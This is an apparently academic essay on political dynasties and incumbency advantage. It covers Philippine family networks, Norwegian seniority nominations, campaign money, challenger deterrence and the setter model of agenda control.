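| Candidate | Family connection | Nomination sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah Pingree | Daughter of a congresswoman | Governor of Maine, Democratic | Won |
| Angus King III | Son of a senator | Governor of Maine, Democratic | Lost |
| Jonathan Bush | Cousin and nephew of presidents | Governor of Maine, Republican | Lost |
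| Stefany Shaheen | Daughter of a senator | US House, New Hampshire, Democratic | Won |
| John E. Sununu | Son and brother of governors | US Senate, New Hampshire, Republican | Won |
| Jack Schlossberg | Grandson of a president | US House, New York, Democratic | Lost |

Three wins out of six is a better record than it may seem, because King and Pingree were competing for the same nomination and at least one of them had to lose. In a primary with five candidates, an average candidate has a 20% chance of winning. But these are races that journalists found interesting, and several of the candidates had advantages besides a well-known name. Sununu, for example, had already served in the Senate. Kail (2026), in *In a populist year, Hannah Pingree united warring Democratic factions*, emphasizes Pingree's ability to unite rival parts of her party, which depends more on relationships than on being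 well known.

There is also little sign of general resentment against political families. In a 2018 poll that Bowman cites, 26% of Americans thought dynasties had a positive impact on politics, 28% a negative one and 26% not much impact. In a few polls from 2007 and 2008, after two decades of presidential candidates named Bush or Clinton, more people called this bad than good, but many said it didn't matter to them. Shaheen narrowly won in New Hampshire even though her main opponent mocked her "fancy last name".

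In *New NYT*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan also argues that voters don't usually punish candidates for coming from political families. He suggests that the advantages of a famous family can get people into a presidential race without the campaign skills their rivals had to learn. The name may then take candidates further than their ability alone would, but not far enough to win.

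## Family networks and party organisations

A political family's contacts may help its members more than its name does. Ties to voters should matter most where people trade votes for favors, often through local go-betweens. Ties to the party members who choose candidates should matter most where parties control who can win.

### A family map of Philippine villages

Cruz, Labonne and Querubin (2017), in *Politician Family Networks and Electoral Outcomes*, measured politicians' family ties to voters in the Philippines. They mapped marriages between families in about 15,000 villages, covering more than 20 million people, and compared the map with the results of the 2010 mayoral elections.

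Surnames make it possible to trace family networks in the Philippines. In 1849 the Spanish governor thought Filipinos chose their surnames too haphazardly for tax collection, so he issued a catalog of 61,000 names, and local officials assigned a different one to each family. As a result, people in the same municipality who share a surname are usually related. Filipinos also have two family names. Men and single women have their mother's maiden name in the middle and their father's name at the end, while married women have their father's name and then their husband's, so a full name shows which two families were joined by marriage. The name of former president Benigno Cojuangco Aquino, for example, shows that a Cojuangco married an Aquino.

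Counting a family's marriage links would be a crude measure of how well connected it is, because a link to a family that knows everyone is worth more than a link to an isolated one. Cruz and colleagues instead used eigenvector centrality, in which a family's score depends on the scores of the families it has married into. Here is an invented village with seven families, where the best-connected family scores 100:

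| Family | Has married into | Number of links | Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 4 | 100 |
| B, C and D (each) | A | 1 | 48 |
| E | A, F | 2 | 67 |
| F | E, G | 2 | 41 |
| G | F | 1 | 20 |

Each family's score is the sum of the scores of the families it is linked to, divided by 2.1, the number that makes all seven scores consistent with each other. For family E, that is (100 + 41) ÷ 2.1, or 67. Family B scores higher than family F, even though B has one link and F has two, because B is linked to the best-connected family.

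Cruz and colleagues use a simple model to explain why centrality should win votes. A villager who needs help with a funeral bill asks someone who knows someone who knows the mayor. If each link in the chain works with probability *α*, a chain of *m* links works with probability *α* to the power *m*. With *α* at 0.8, a single link works 80% of the time and a chain of three links 51% of the time. Adding up these probabilities over all the chains between the voters and candidate A gives A's centrality, K(A). Against candidate B, A's expected share of the vote is

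½ + b·[K(A) − K(B)] ÷ (2Nσ)

Here *b* is the value of a favor to a voter, *N* is the number of voters, and *σ* measures how much voters differ in their other reasons for liking a candidate. If *b* is zero, centrality has no effect. The Philippine results may therefore not apply to countries where people can get a permit or a hospital bed without knowing anyone.

### Who runs and who gets votes

Families with a candidate for mayor were on average at the 87th percentile of centrality in their municipality. In 2010, 0.09% of all families had a candidate, and one standard deviation more centrality was associated with an increase of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of having one, more than four times that average. The increase fell to 0.3 points after controlling for the family's size, education and occupations, and to about 0.1 points with the most detailed controls, which also cover land,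 possessions and whether the family held office in the colonial period. Cruz and colleagues don't claim that centrality causes people to run, since central families may differ in unmeasured ways.

Their evidence on votes is stronger because they compared each candidate's results across villages. A candidate's experience and party are the same throughout a municipality, but the centrality of the candidate's family can differ from village to village. An increase of one standard deviation in centrality, equivalent to about 12 more links to other families, added 1.3 percentage points to the candidate's vote share, which averaged 26% of registered voters.

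The next table shows how the estimate changes under different checks. All the estimates control for differences between villages and for the size, education and occupations of the candidate's family in each village.

| Check | Votes gained per standard deviation, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate with these controls | 1.4 (0.3) |
| Also controlling for household possessions | 1.3 (0.2) |
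| Families with no earlier candidate for mayor | 1.4 (0.4) |
| Families with an earlier candidate for mayor | 1.5 (0.3) |
| Leaving out the village where the candidate has most relatives | 0.9 (0.2) |
| Network of people over 45 only | 0.8 (0.2) |
| Most detailed controls, including land | 0.6 (0.3) |

Wealth is the most obvious alternative explanation, because a family may own more in the villages where it is central. In their appendix, Cruz and colleagues report that, in the areas with land records, the estimate for centrality was 0.87 points before controlling for the family's share of village land and 0.86 points afterwards. Being the largest landowner in a village was associated with a larger gain than centrality, at 4.7 additional points.

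Past office is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a mayor could arrange useful marriages for relatives, making the network a result of power. But centrality helped families about as much when they had had no candidate for mayor between 1988 and 2007. Some of these families may still have held lower offices, such as village head. The network of people over 45 mostly reflects marriages from before recent elections, so recent officeholding is less likely to have shaped it. The effect is smaller in that network but still clear.

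The estimates suggest an effect of between 0.5 and 1.5 points. This is much smaller than the personal incumbency advantage in the US House, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because candidates can differ by several standard deviations and the network may also affect who runs.

### Favors and go-betweens

A central family is also well known, so the extra votes might come from name recognition. To test this, Cruz and colleagues looked at mayoral candidates who ran unopposed. Voters could still stay home or leave the ballot blank, and these candidates received votes from about 61% of registered voters on average. They did no better in villages where their families were central. Cruz and colleagues conclude that networks help only when a candidate has a reason to mobilize them.

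This test is weaker than it looks, because a familiar name helps voters choose between candidates and so might also make no difference in an uncontested race. In a survey in 12 other municipalities, voters didn't rate candidates as more honest, approachable or experienced in villages where the candidates' families were central. A better reputation is therefore an unlikely explanation, but familiarity alone could still account for some of the effect.

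A 2016 survey of about 3,400 households provides more direct evidence that favors matter. In the survey, 18% said they had a direct connection to the mayor, 41% could reach the mayor through one other person, and the rest needed at least two. About 40% reported that a candidate had offered them money for their vote. This share fell by 3 to 4 percentage points with each additional step away from the mayor, and most of the drop was among people who voted for the mayor. Excluding the mayor's own relatives didn't change the pattern, so mayors weren't simply looking after their families.

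Candidates can also benefit from other people's networks. The winning candidate for mayor received 0.4 to 0.8 points more in villages where the village head's family was one standard deviation more central. Village heads often act as brokers between politicians and voters, but Cruz and colleagues couldn't see which candidate each head supported, so this result is only suggestive. They also looked at candidates for vice mayor and council, whose party affiliations they did know. A candidate for mayor received 0.2 to 0.8 points more where the best-connected of these candidates from the same party was one standard deviation more central.

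Well-connected families may also be useful to a government that doesn't depend on fair elections. In *Family Ties, Social Control, and Authoritarian Distribution to Elites*, Bandiera, Larreguy Arbesu and Mangonnet (2026) found that more central local families were more likely to receive illegal grants of public land during Paraguay's 1954–1988 dictatorship. Places with more central families also had more ruling party members and more repression. Bandiera and colleagues see this as a sign that the regime used such families to control the people around them.

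### Asking incumbents first in Norway

A candidate with no cousins in the village can still win if the right people in the party put them in a good place on the ballot. Norwegian parties usually set up a committee to find candidates for local elections. According to Cirone, Cox and Fiva (2020), in *Seniority-based Nominations and Political Careers*, the committee typically asks people in this order:

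1. current council members, whether they want another term
2. previous candidates, whether they want to run again
3. other local party members
4. people outside the party who sympathize with it

Voters in local elections can support individual candidates, but the party can give some of its candidates a head start equal to 25% of its list's votes. If 1,000 people vote for the list, a favored candidate starts with 250 extra personal votes. According to Fiva et al. (2024), it is extremely hard for other candidates on the list to compete with those in similar advantaged places.

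Fiva and Røhr (2018), in *Climbing the ranks*, used local elections from 2003 to 2015 to compare the last candidate on a party's list to win a seat with the first to miss out. Barely winning raised the chance of being elected next time by about 9 percentage points, or 43%, which implies an increase from roughly 21% to 30%. The advantage is personal rather than partisan, because both candidates belonged to the same party in the same town.

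Parties contributed to the incumbency advantage by giving narrow winners safer places on the next list. Cirone and colleagues estimate that narrow winners were about 4 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to get a head start next time. They were also about twice as likely to move into a leadership position, such as mayor or deputy mayor. Narrow winners and losers ran again at about the same rate, so the advantage didn't come from staying in politics, as much of it does in the United States. Fiva and Røhr also found no evidence that voters contributed to it.

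### Promotion by seniority

Cirone and colleagues argue that Norwegian parties follow two unwritten rules. Incumbents in good standing get renominated if they want to be, and open places go preferentially to people who already hold a lower office. They describe a party's choice with a score for each possible candidate:

S = (1 − σ)q + σs

Here *q* is a person's ability, *s* is their seniority, and *σ* is now the weight the party gives to seniority, between 0 and 1. Narrow winners and narrow losers should have the same ability on average, but the winners gain seniority by serving. If the party then favors the winners, it must give some weight to seniority (*σ* > 0), unless serving a term has also made them more able.

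The rules seem to operate at higher levels too. Cirone and colleagues compared top candidates on local lists who became mayor with top candidates from the same party and parliamentary district who didn't. The mayors were about 15 percentage points more likely to run for parliament later and 2.5 points more likely to win a seat there. Candidates lower on the mayor's list gained no advantage, which suggests that the party's local strength doesn't explain the difference. The comparison can't rule out that better candidates are more likely to become mayor.

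The evidence for parliament is more convincing because it comes from close contests. Candidates who narrowly won their first seat were about 25 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be on the party's next list, and more than twice as likely to be in a winnable place on it.

Parties might still be rewarding skills that members learn in office. Cirone and colleagues offer two arguments against this:

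- Skills that are useful to any party should lead to bidding between parties, and members should sometimes switch. Only 13 of 1,108 members of parliament switched between the main parties during their postwar careers. But most politicians presumably also believe in their party's policies, which would keep them from switching even if their skills were in demand.
- When a member of parliament dies, the next candidate on the list takes over. Those who took over late in the term had less time to learn, yet they did as well at the next nomination as those who took over early. There were only 16 people in each group, however, so moderate differences could easily go unnoticed.

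Skill probably explains some of the advantage, but it would have to grow very quickly to explain all of it. Cirone and colleagues also count contacts with the party's leaders and nominators as part of seniority, because those contacts lose their value if the politician leaves. This definition is sensible for studying parties, but it means we can't separate the effect of knowing people from the effect of waiting one's turn in their results.

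A politician can introduce a daughter to the nominating committee but can't give her twenty years of seniority. A party that promotes strictly by seniority therefore protects its incumbents while making their relatives start at the bottom. This may help explain why Fiva and Smith found a large advantage for narrow winners in Norway but no clear effect on their relatives.

### Japan's reform and Irish ministers

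Japan changed its electoral rules in the 1990s, which makes it possible to see whether dynasties depend on such rules. Before the change, most districts for the lower house elected three to five members, and each voter chose one candidate. The Liberal Democratic Party, which governed for most of the postwar period, usually ran several candidates in a district. These candidates couldn't rely on the party label to beat each other, so they built personal support groups, called *kōenkai*. When a member retired or died, the group needed a successor its supporters would accept, and a son was often the easiest choice.

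A reform in 1994 replaced this system with single-member districts and party lists. Each party now normally has one candidate per district, the party label matters more, and party leaders have more say over who runs. In his 2018 book *Dynasties and Democracy*, Daniel Smith found that the party recruited a smaller share of its new candidates from political families after the reform. The share in parliament changed more slowly because sitting members from these families could stay.

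The decline fits the idea that relatives benefit most where candidates depend on personal organizations. But the reform changed both how people vote and how much control party leaders have, so the decline can't be attributed to leaders alone. New rules on political money were also introduced at the same time, and the party later experimented with open recruitment of candidates. Still, the result goes against a common worry that stronger party leaders would hand more seats to their friends' children.

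Leaders can still favor political families later, when they appoint ministers. In *Political Dynasties and the Selection of Cabinet Ministers* (2017), Smith and Shane Martin found that Irish members of parliament with a relative who had served in the cabinet were more likely to become ministers themselves. Greater popularity with voters didn't explain this. Van Coppenolle found a similar pattern in Britain before 1910. Prime ministers may favor families they know, or ministers' children may have learned at home how government works. Selection remains a possible explanation in both countries.

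### Which came first, the office or the network

Whether political connections come before office or result from it seems to depend on the kind of tie. In the Philippines, family networks often come before office, since centrality in them also helps families that have never run for mayor. In Norway, a candidate's standing in the party is partly a result of office, since narrow winners and losers start from about the same position and only the winners move up. Both probably happen in both countries. A Philippine mayor can gain grateful supporters and new relatives by marriage, and a Norwegian newcomer likely needs some friends in the party to get on the list.

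In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, a network that a family had before any member held office is part of its political capital, *k*, and can pass to the next generation through *δ*. Only ties gained by holding office count toward *γ*, or self-perpetuation. The Philippine findings about centrality therefore help explain why certain families keep winning, but they are mostly evidence of selection. Querubin's evidence from close elections suggests that holding office also helps relatives in the Philippines, though the reason could be public money and jobs rather than new contacts.

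Researchers could map Philippine family networks again some years later to test whether holding office builds them. If families that narrowly won the mayor's office had since married into more central families than narrow losers did, that would mean office builds the network. For parties, the most useful records would be lists of nominating committee members. If contacts matter, a former member's relatives should do better while the member's old colleagues still choose the candidates, and lose that advantage as those colleagues leave.

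## Campaign money, personal wealth and absent challengers

Contacts made in office can bring in money as well as votes. American incumbents raise far more than their challengers, but some of this gap probably exists because stronger candidates are more likely both to win office and to attract donations. To account for this, Fouirnaies and Hall (2014), in *The financial incumbency advantage*, compared parties that barely won a seat with parties that barely lost one.

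A party that barely won a seat received about 60% of the money given to the two parties' candidates in the next campaign for that seat, compared with 35 to 40% for a party that barely lost. The gap of 20 to 25 percentage points was similar in the US House and in state legislatures. Fouirnaies (2015) estimates the gain at about $275,000 for a House campaign and $28,000 for a state legislative campaign, in 1990 prices, in *Essays on Campaign Finance and Political Power*, a thesis that includes this study.

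### Who gives the extra money

Interest groups that want legislators' attention gain little from supporting candidates who lose. Fouirnaies and Hall therefore separated donors who mainly want access, such as corporations, trade associations and unions, from individuals and ideological groups, who mostly support candidates they agree with. In the House, a narrow win raised a party's share of money from access-seeking donors by about 41 percentage points and its share from other donors by 17. In state legislatures, the increases were 32 and 10 points. Access-seeking groups supplied about 60% of the extra money in the House and 71% in the states.

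The shift was especially large in heavily regulated industries such as energy and health care. It was about 50 to 70 points for corporations but only about 20 for unions, which have close ties to the Democrats and rarely switch when a Republican wins.

The perks of office don't seem to explain the extra money. Members of the House can send free mail only within their own districts, so if perks explained the money, local donors would respond to incumbency much more than donors elsewhere. But groups in other states also moved more than 30 points toward the winning party, and groups in the member's own state moved only 6 points more, a difference that could be chance. Practice at fundraising doesn't explain it either, because long-serving members received about the same share as first-term incumbents. That similarity fits the access explanation, since a new member can vote on bills immediately,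 although donors do give more to legislators who gain control of a committee.

### How many votes the money buys

Donations can help a candidate win, but donors may also give to a candidate because they expect that candidate to win. A company has a reason to give to the likely winner even if it believes its money will change no votes. If incumbents are likely to win because voters know their names, they will attract donations even if the money has no effect on the result.

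Close elections show that winning brings a candidate more money and more votes, but not whether the extra money causes the gain in votes. To find that out, researchers would need an instrument for money.

Fouirnaies and Hall roughly estimated how much the financial advantage adds to an incumbent's vote by multiplying the extra dollars by other researchers' estimates of how many votes a dollar buys. It could be worth up to 1.4 percentage points in House elections and up to 6 points in state legislative elections, where campaigns are much cheaper. The House figure is at most a fifth of an incumbency advantage of 7 or 8 points. The state figure seems too high, because Uppal estimated the entire advantage in state legislatures at 5.3 points for a slightly earlier period.

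In *Do Incumbents Still Enjoy a Financial Advantage?*, Myers, Silfa and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 2022. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a narrow win added to a party's share of donations and votes at the next election. Corporate PACs are committees through which companies and their trade groups donate to campaigns.

| Effect of a narrow win on the party's share of | Congress, to 2010 | Congress, after 2010 | State legislatures, to 2010 | State legislatures, after 2010 |
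|---|---|---|---|---|
| All donations | 24.4 | 15.4 | 22.9 | 17.4 |
| Corporate PACs' donations | 49.4 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| Individuals' donations | 13.9 | 2.7 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Votes | 11.0 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 5.9 |

Much like voters, individual donors now pay more attention to party than to incumbency. The change was largest among small donors. Donors who had made at least ten donations still favored incumbents almost as much as before.

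Corporate PACs, by contrast, favored incumbents in Congress even more after 2010, although incumbency was worth fewer votes than before. If PACs gave only because incumbents were likely to win, their preference should have weakened, at least in the close districts these estimates come from. This suggests they value access to whoever holds the seat now, even if that person may soon lose it.

The decline in donations is also too small to explain the decline in votes. If the whole financial advantage in the House added at most 1.4 points to incumbents' vote, losing a bit more than a third of it would lower their vote by at most about half a point. The vote advantage in Congress fell by 6.5 points. Stronger party loyalty probably reduced both the financial advantage and the vote advantage.

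### Wealth that a family can inherit

Office can also make politicians richer, and they can leave that money to their children. In *MPs for Sale?*, Eggers and Hainmueller (2009) studied British politicians who entered the House of Commons between 1950 and 1970 and had since died. They compared these politicians' estates with those of candidates who lost, both in close elections and among candidates of similar age, education and occupation.

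Conservative MPs died almost twice as rich as similar Conservatives who never won a seat, while Labour MPs had no discernible gain. An MP's salary can't explain the Conservatives' gain, because it was modest compared with what they had typically earned before. Winning also had no effect on how long they lived, so they didn't have more years to save.

Outside jobs are a better explanation for the Conservatives' extra wealth. Winning a seat more than tripled a Conservative's chance of later becoming a director of a publicly traded company. Nigel Lawson, for instance, joined the board of Barclays in 1990, four months after resigning as finance minister and while still an MP. The bank paid him £100,000 a year, about four times his parliamentary salary. Eggers and Hainmueller calculate that directorships alone could account for a sizable part of the extra wealth.

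"MPs for Sale?" suggests that Labour MPs missed out on the financial gains from office largely because trade unions financed their party. The unions had enough control over the party to secure many MPs' loyalty without outbidding companies. Conservative MPs had no single dominant backer and could work for whichever firms wanted them. The value of a seat to a family may therefore depend on how the MP's party is organized, even within the same parliament.

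In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, wealth gained from office counts toward self-perpetuation only if it helps a relative gain power. A larger inheritance might give an heir time to pursue a political career, but the study measured estates, not heirs' careers. Researchers could use the party difference to test whether inherited money matters much. If it does, relatives of Conservatives who narrowly won should have gained more politically than relatives of similar Labour winners.

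Members of the US Congress now have fewer ways to gain such wealth. Senators could sit on corporate boards until 1977 and House members until about 1990, but Congress has since banned its members from almost all outside employment. They can still take well-paid jobs after they leave office.

### Why strong challengers stay away

An incumbent may also win because the strongest opponent never runs. Many of the best candidates for a seat in Congress already hold a lower office, which they usually have to give up to run. Suppose a state senator considers a House seat four times as valuable as her present one. If losing would leave her with nothing, she should run only if her chance of winning is above 25%. If her chance is 40% in an open race and 15% against the incumbent, she should wait for the incumbent to retire.

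Erikson and Titiunik point out that a talented politician may scare off opponents by talent alone, which is selection rather than an effect of holding office. Deterring challengers counts as part of the incumbency advantage only when opponents stay away because the politician holds the seat.

Butler (2009), in *A regression discontinuity design analysis of the incumbency advantage and tenure*, compared House members who had barely won their last election and found that those who had served longer got 2.3 percentage points more of the vote at the next election than first-term members did. His other results suggest that deterring strong challengers is an important reason for the difference. Money is an unlikely reason, since Fouirnaies and Hall found that longer-serving members don't receive a larger share of donations. Chance decides who wins a near-tie but not how long the winner has served,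 so some of the 2.3 points could reflect other differences between veterans and first-term members.

### Six percent or forty percent

Estimates of how much of the incumbency advantage comes from deterring strong challengers differ widely. All of them count a challenger as strong if he or she has held elected office before.

Hall and Snyder (2013), in *How Much of the Incumbency Advantage is Due to Scare-Off?*, found very little deterrence of experienced challengers after close elections. Among House races in which the winner got less than 52% of the vote, 50.1% of the losing party's candidates had held office before. At the next election, when the losing party faced an incumbent, the share was 49.9%. The share fell from 51% to 42% for statewide offices and from 26% to 21% for state senates.

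Their main estimates use the gap between the two parties' chances of running an experienced candidate, leaving out the experience the winner gains from the new term. In the House, a narrow win widened this gap by 12 percentage points. Hall and Snyder then assumed that experience is worth half as much as incumbency, which adds 41 points to a party's chance of winning. The part due to deterrence is

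0.12 × (41 ÷ 2) = 2.5 points

which is 6% of the 41. The assumption is fairly generous, because an earlier study by Gary Jacobson found that experience adds 10 to 16 points to a challenger's chance of winning, not 20.5. The last column of the table shows what happens if experience is worth as much as incumbency itself, which is almost certainly too much.

| Office | Change in the experience gap | Advantage in the chance of winning | Share due to deterrence | Share if experience is worth as much as incumbency |
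|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House | 12 points | 41 points | 6% | 12% |
| Statewide offices | 15 points | 43 points | 7% | 15% |
| State senates | 10 points | 30 points | 5% | 10% |

None of the estimated changes in the experience gap is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimates are imprecise. If the change for the House were 31 points, the top of its 95% interval, deterrence would explain about 16% of the incumbency advantage, or 31% under the extreme assumption.

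Ban, Llaudet and Snyder (2014), in *Challenger Quality and the Incumbency Advantage*, reached a much higher figure for state senates, using elections from 2002 to 2010 in eleven states with term limits. Experienced challengers may wait until an incumbent is in trouble, which would make experience look more valuable than it is, so they used term limits in the lower house as an instrument. A state representative who reaches the limit has to seek another office or leave politics, at least for a while, and the timing has little to do with how vulnerable the local senator is. Where at least one such representative lived in the district, 47% of incumbent senators faced an experienced challenger, compared with 7% elsewhere.

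In one version of their results, an experienced challenger costs the incumbent 4.5 percentage points of the vote, and incumbency lowers the chance of facing one by 56 points. Deterrence is then worth

4.5 × 0.56 = 2.5 points

They divide this by an incumbency advantage of 5.8 points to get 43%. They get 32 to 37% from three other versions and summarize the range as 30 to 40%.

This calculation uses too small a total. The 5.8 points come from a regression that holds the challenger's experience constant, so they don't include the 2.5 points gained from deterrence. Adding those would raise the total to 8.3 points and make deterrence's share 30%. The same correction lowers the share in the other versions to between 24 and 27%.

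The 56 points are a larger problem, because they don't seem to measure deterrence at all. The regression scores each race +1 if only the Republicans have an experienced candidate, −1 if only the Democrats do and 0 otherwise, and it ignores the experience of incumbents. Suppose a Democratic state representative beats a Republican newcomer for an open seat in a safe Democratic district. The score is −1. At the next election the same Democrat, now the incumbent, faces another newcomer, and the score is 0. It has moved a full point toward the Republicans, although no experienced Republican stayed away. If one had, that would have moved the score toward the Democrats.

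Hall and Snyder's state senate data allow a more direct calculation. After close races for open seats, the losing party's share of experienced candidates fell by 5.5 points. If each experienced challenger lowers the incumbent's vote share by 4.5 points, deterrence adds about a quarter of a point, or roughly 4% of the total. The two studies therefore differ mainly in their estimates of how many challengers incumbents deter, rather than in how much those challengers matter.

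The choice of races can also affect the answer. Ban and colleagues included safe districts, while Hall and Snyder looked only at places where the last election was close and a challenger could reasonably hope to win. Deterrence may be greater in safer seats, but an experienced Republican might avoid a heavily Democratic district even if the seat were open, in which case the incumbent isn't the reason for staying out.

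Hall and Snyder suggest why challengers in close districts are less cautious than the theory predicts. Many local officials face election in odd-numbered years and can run for a higher office without giving up their own. Others are about to reach a term limit and have little to lose. Hall and Snyder's low estimate is more convincing than the estimate of 30 to 40%, at least for close seats. But prior office is only one sign of a strong candidate, so incumbents may still deter wealthy or well-known people who have never held office.

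### Why the shares cannot be added up

Money and deterrence are partly the same advantage, because a large campaign fund can keep opponents away. Deterrence can also bring in money by keeping strong challengers out of the race, since donors who want access prefer incumbents to challengers with little chance of winning (Brown 2014).

British spending limits provide some evidence that money affects who runs. Fouirnaies studied changes in these limits between 1885 and 2010, some of which happened because officials reclassified a constituency from a borough to a county or the reverse. Higher limits led to fewer candidates and less competition, and incumbents outspent challengers by more on advertising and campaign managers. Some of the candidates who stayed out may have been from small parties with no hope of winning, so this is only indirect evidence that money deters strong rivals.

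An invented example shows how this overlap affects the arithmetic. Suppose an incumbent has an 8-point advantage, with 3 points from a familiar name, 2 from extra advertising and 3 from the absence of a strong challenger. Suppose also that the challenger stays away only because of the incumbent's campaign fund.

| What the incumbent loses | Points lost | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar name | 3 | 38% |
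| The extra money | 5 | 63% |
| The absence of a strong challenger | 3 | 38% |

Without the extra money, the incumbent loses 2 points from the missing advertising and 3 points from facing the strong challenger. The three shares add up to nearly 140% because they count the 3 points from deterrence twice.

The sum can also be too low. Suppose instead that advertising matters only in a serious contest. An incumbent who lost the extra money but faced a weak challenger might lose no points, and one who faced a strong challenger but could still outspend them might lose only 2. An incumbent without either protection might lose 6 points, although the separate losses add up to only 2.

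Researchers therefore can't subtract the third that Prior attributes to television, the 1.4 points for money and the 6% for deterrence from the total and attribute the rest to networks or agenda control. Each figure estimates what would happen if one advantage disappeared, and that depends on which other advantages the incumbent still has.

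## Control over agendas, budgets and appointments

Some powers come with the post, whoever holds it. A committee chair can decide which bills get a vote, a member of Congress can steer public money to a district, and a mayor can hire people. These powers can therefore add to the incumbency advantage only if officeholders use them to win votes or to build up something that they or their relatives can keep.

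### The power to make the only offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, described what political scientists now call the setter model of agenda control. One person or group, the setter, makes a proposal, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the status quo applies. The law usually fixes the status quo in advance, for instance as last year's budget or no spending at all.

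Suppose a school superintendent wants as large a budget as possible, while the voter whose support decides the outcome wants to spend 50. The current budget is 30. If this voter dislikes overspending as much as underspending, 70 is as bad as 30, so the voter will accept anything from 30 to 70. The superintendent therefore proposes 70, and it passes. A competing proposal of 50 would defeat 70, so the superintendent's power depends on being the only one who can make a proposal.

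If *m* is the amount the voter wants and *q* is the status quo, the setter obtains

2m − q when q is below m

q when q is m or more

For a voter who wants 50, this gives the following results.

| Status quo | What the voter accepts | What the setter obtains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 70 |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 |
| 50 | Only 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 60 |

As long as the status quo is below what the voter wants, a worse status quo means a larger budget. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is nearly useless, voters will approve a very expensive new one, even if all of them would have preferred something cheaper. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal were wary of a 1970s proposal in Congress to review agencies' budgets from zero every five years. Legislators can't let an essential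 program close, so an agency that controls the budget proposal might get more money when the alternative is no budget than when the alternative is its existing one.

They also suggested a test using Oregon's school districts, which could raise a certain amount without asking voters. This limit depended on what each district had spent in 1916. If a setter controls the proposal, districts with a low limit should end up spending more than similar districts with a higher one, but if voters can choose among competing proposals, the limit shouldn't affect spending.

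In the model, there is only one vote, everyone turns out, and the setter knows exactly what voters will accept. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. But a more realistic model doesn't necessarily make the setter weaker. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, let the setter make several proposals in a row, each starting from whatever passed last. In many settings, the setter then gets her favorite outcome whatever the initial status quo.

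Dividing money is one such setting. Suppose three legislators have $30 each, a majority decides, and only Ann can make proposals. She offers Bob $35, keeps $55 and leaves Carl with nothing, and Bob votes for it. Next she offers Carl $5, keeps $85 and leaves Bob with nothing. Bob might foresee this, but if he refuses, Ann can make the first deal with Carl instead. Ali and colleagues prove that such foresight doesn't protect the voters. In the school example, by contrast, further proposals wouldn't help the superintendent, because a voter who has 70 and wants 50 will never agree to more than 70.

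A real committee chair has less freedom than Ann, because the majority can usually replace the chair or change the rules. Many political scientists therefore see committee chairs and party leaders as agents of their party or chamber with little power of their own, but this view needs to be tested against evidence.

### Donations to legislative leaders

Fouirnaies (2017), in *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?*, measured what these positions are worth to companies and trade groups. His data cover all 99 US state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2012, with more than 45,000 observations, each of one legislator in one session. Good politicians are more likely to become leaders and to attract donations, so he compared each legislator's donations before and after gaining a post, then subtracted the change among colleagues in the same chamber who didn't gain one.

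The average legislator received 1.34% of the business donations in the chamber. Becoming a party leader added 0.87 percentage points to this share, and becoming a committee chair added 0.17. In dollars, donations rose by roughly 46% for party leaders and 21% for chairs. The presiding officer, usually called the speaker, gained the most, at 1.75 points. Speakers gained more where they had more formal powers, such as choosing committee chairs and deciding which committee gets a bill, though this difference was just short of statistical significance.

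Donors were also selective about which chair they supported. Before legislators became chair of the committee that regulates an industry, that industry gave them about 2.0% of its donations, and other industries gave them 1.5%. Afterwards the shares were 3.3% and 1.8%. The effect of the chair is the difference between the two changes:

(3.3 − 2.0) − (1.8 − 1.5) = 1.0 point

Fouirnaies estimated 0.94 points with more detailed controls. If donors were only rewarding promising politicians, oil companies would have no reason to prefer the energy committee chair to the education committee chair.

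He suggests that this could explain why companies donate even though most studies find that donations don't change how legislators vote. Researchers can count votes only on bills that reach the floor, so they miss cases where a chair quietly lets a bill die in committee.

Similar things happen in Congress. According to *PAC donations flow to new committee chairs* (Salant, 2025), Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, raised $851,493 in the first nine months of his 2023–24 campaign and more than tripled his fundraising after becoming chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025.

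### Chairs and ordinary committee members

Donations reflect what donors expect, which may not be what they get. Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler looked for more direct signs of influence in Congress, first in federal spending and then in lawmaking. In 2007–2010, senators on the Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills, obtained twice as much money for local projects as other senators. But Berry and Fowler report in *The power of committee chairs* that senators about to join the committee were already getting just as much. The committee attracted senators who were good at obtaining this money, and joining didn't make them better at it.

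They extended the comparison to nearly all committees and nearly all federal spending. An ordinary committee seat made little difference to how much money a member brought home, even in the committee's own field. A member who joined the Agriculture Committee, for example, didn't bring home more agricultural spending. But chairs of Appropriations subcommittees gained much more money for their constituents within their subcommittee's field.

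The Niskanen Center's *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy?* describes research by Leah Rosenstiel, who finds that committee members still change policy to benefit their states. So Berry and Fowler's result probably doesn't prove that ordinary seats are worthless, but the contrast between ordinary members and chairs is large.

Chairs also become more effective lawmakers. Berry and Fowler (2018), in *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs*, scored members on how far their bills advanced toward becoming law. Members' scores were fairly flat before they became chair, then rose sharply and stayed high while they held the post. Donations rose as well, often slightly before the appointment, because experienced donors could guess who the next chair would be.

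However, the score partly reflects the position a member holds. Congress has to pass certain large bills to keep defense or transport programs running, and whoever chairs the committee introduces them and gets the credit. LegBranch's *If we want to improve lawmaking* mentions John Mica, who scored 14 times the House average as chair of the Transportation Committee, although a former Republican colleague called his main bill the worst of its kind in 35 years.

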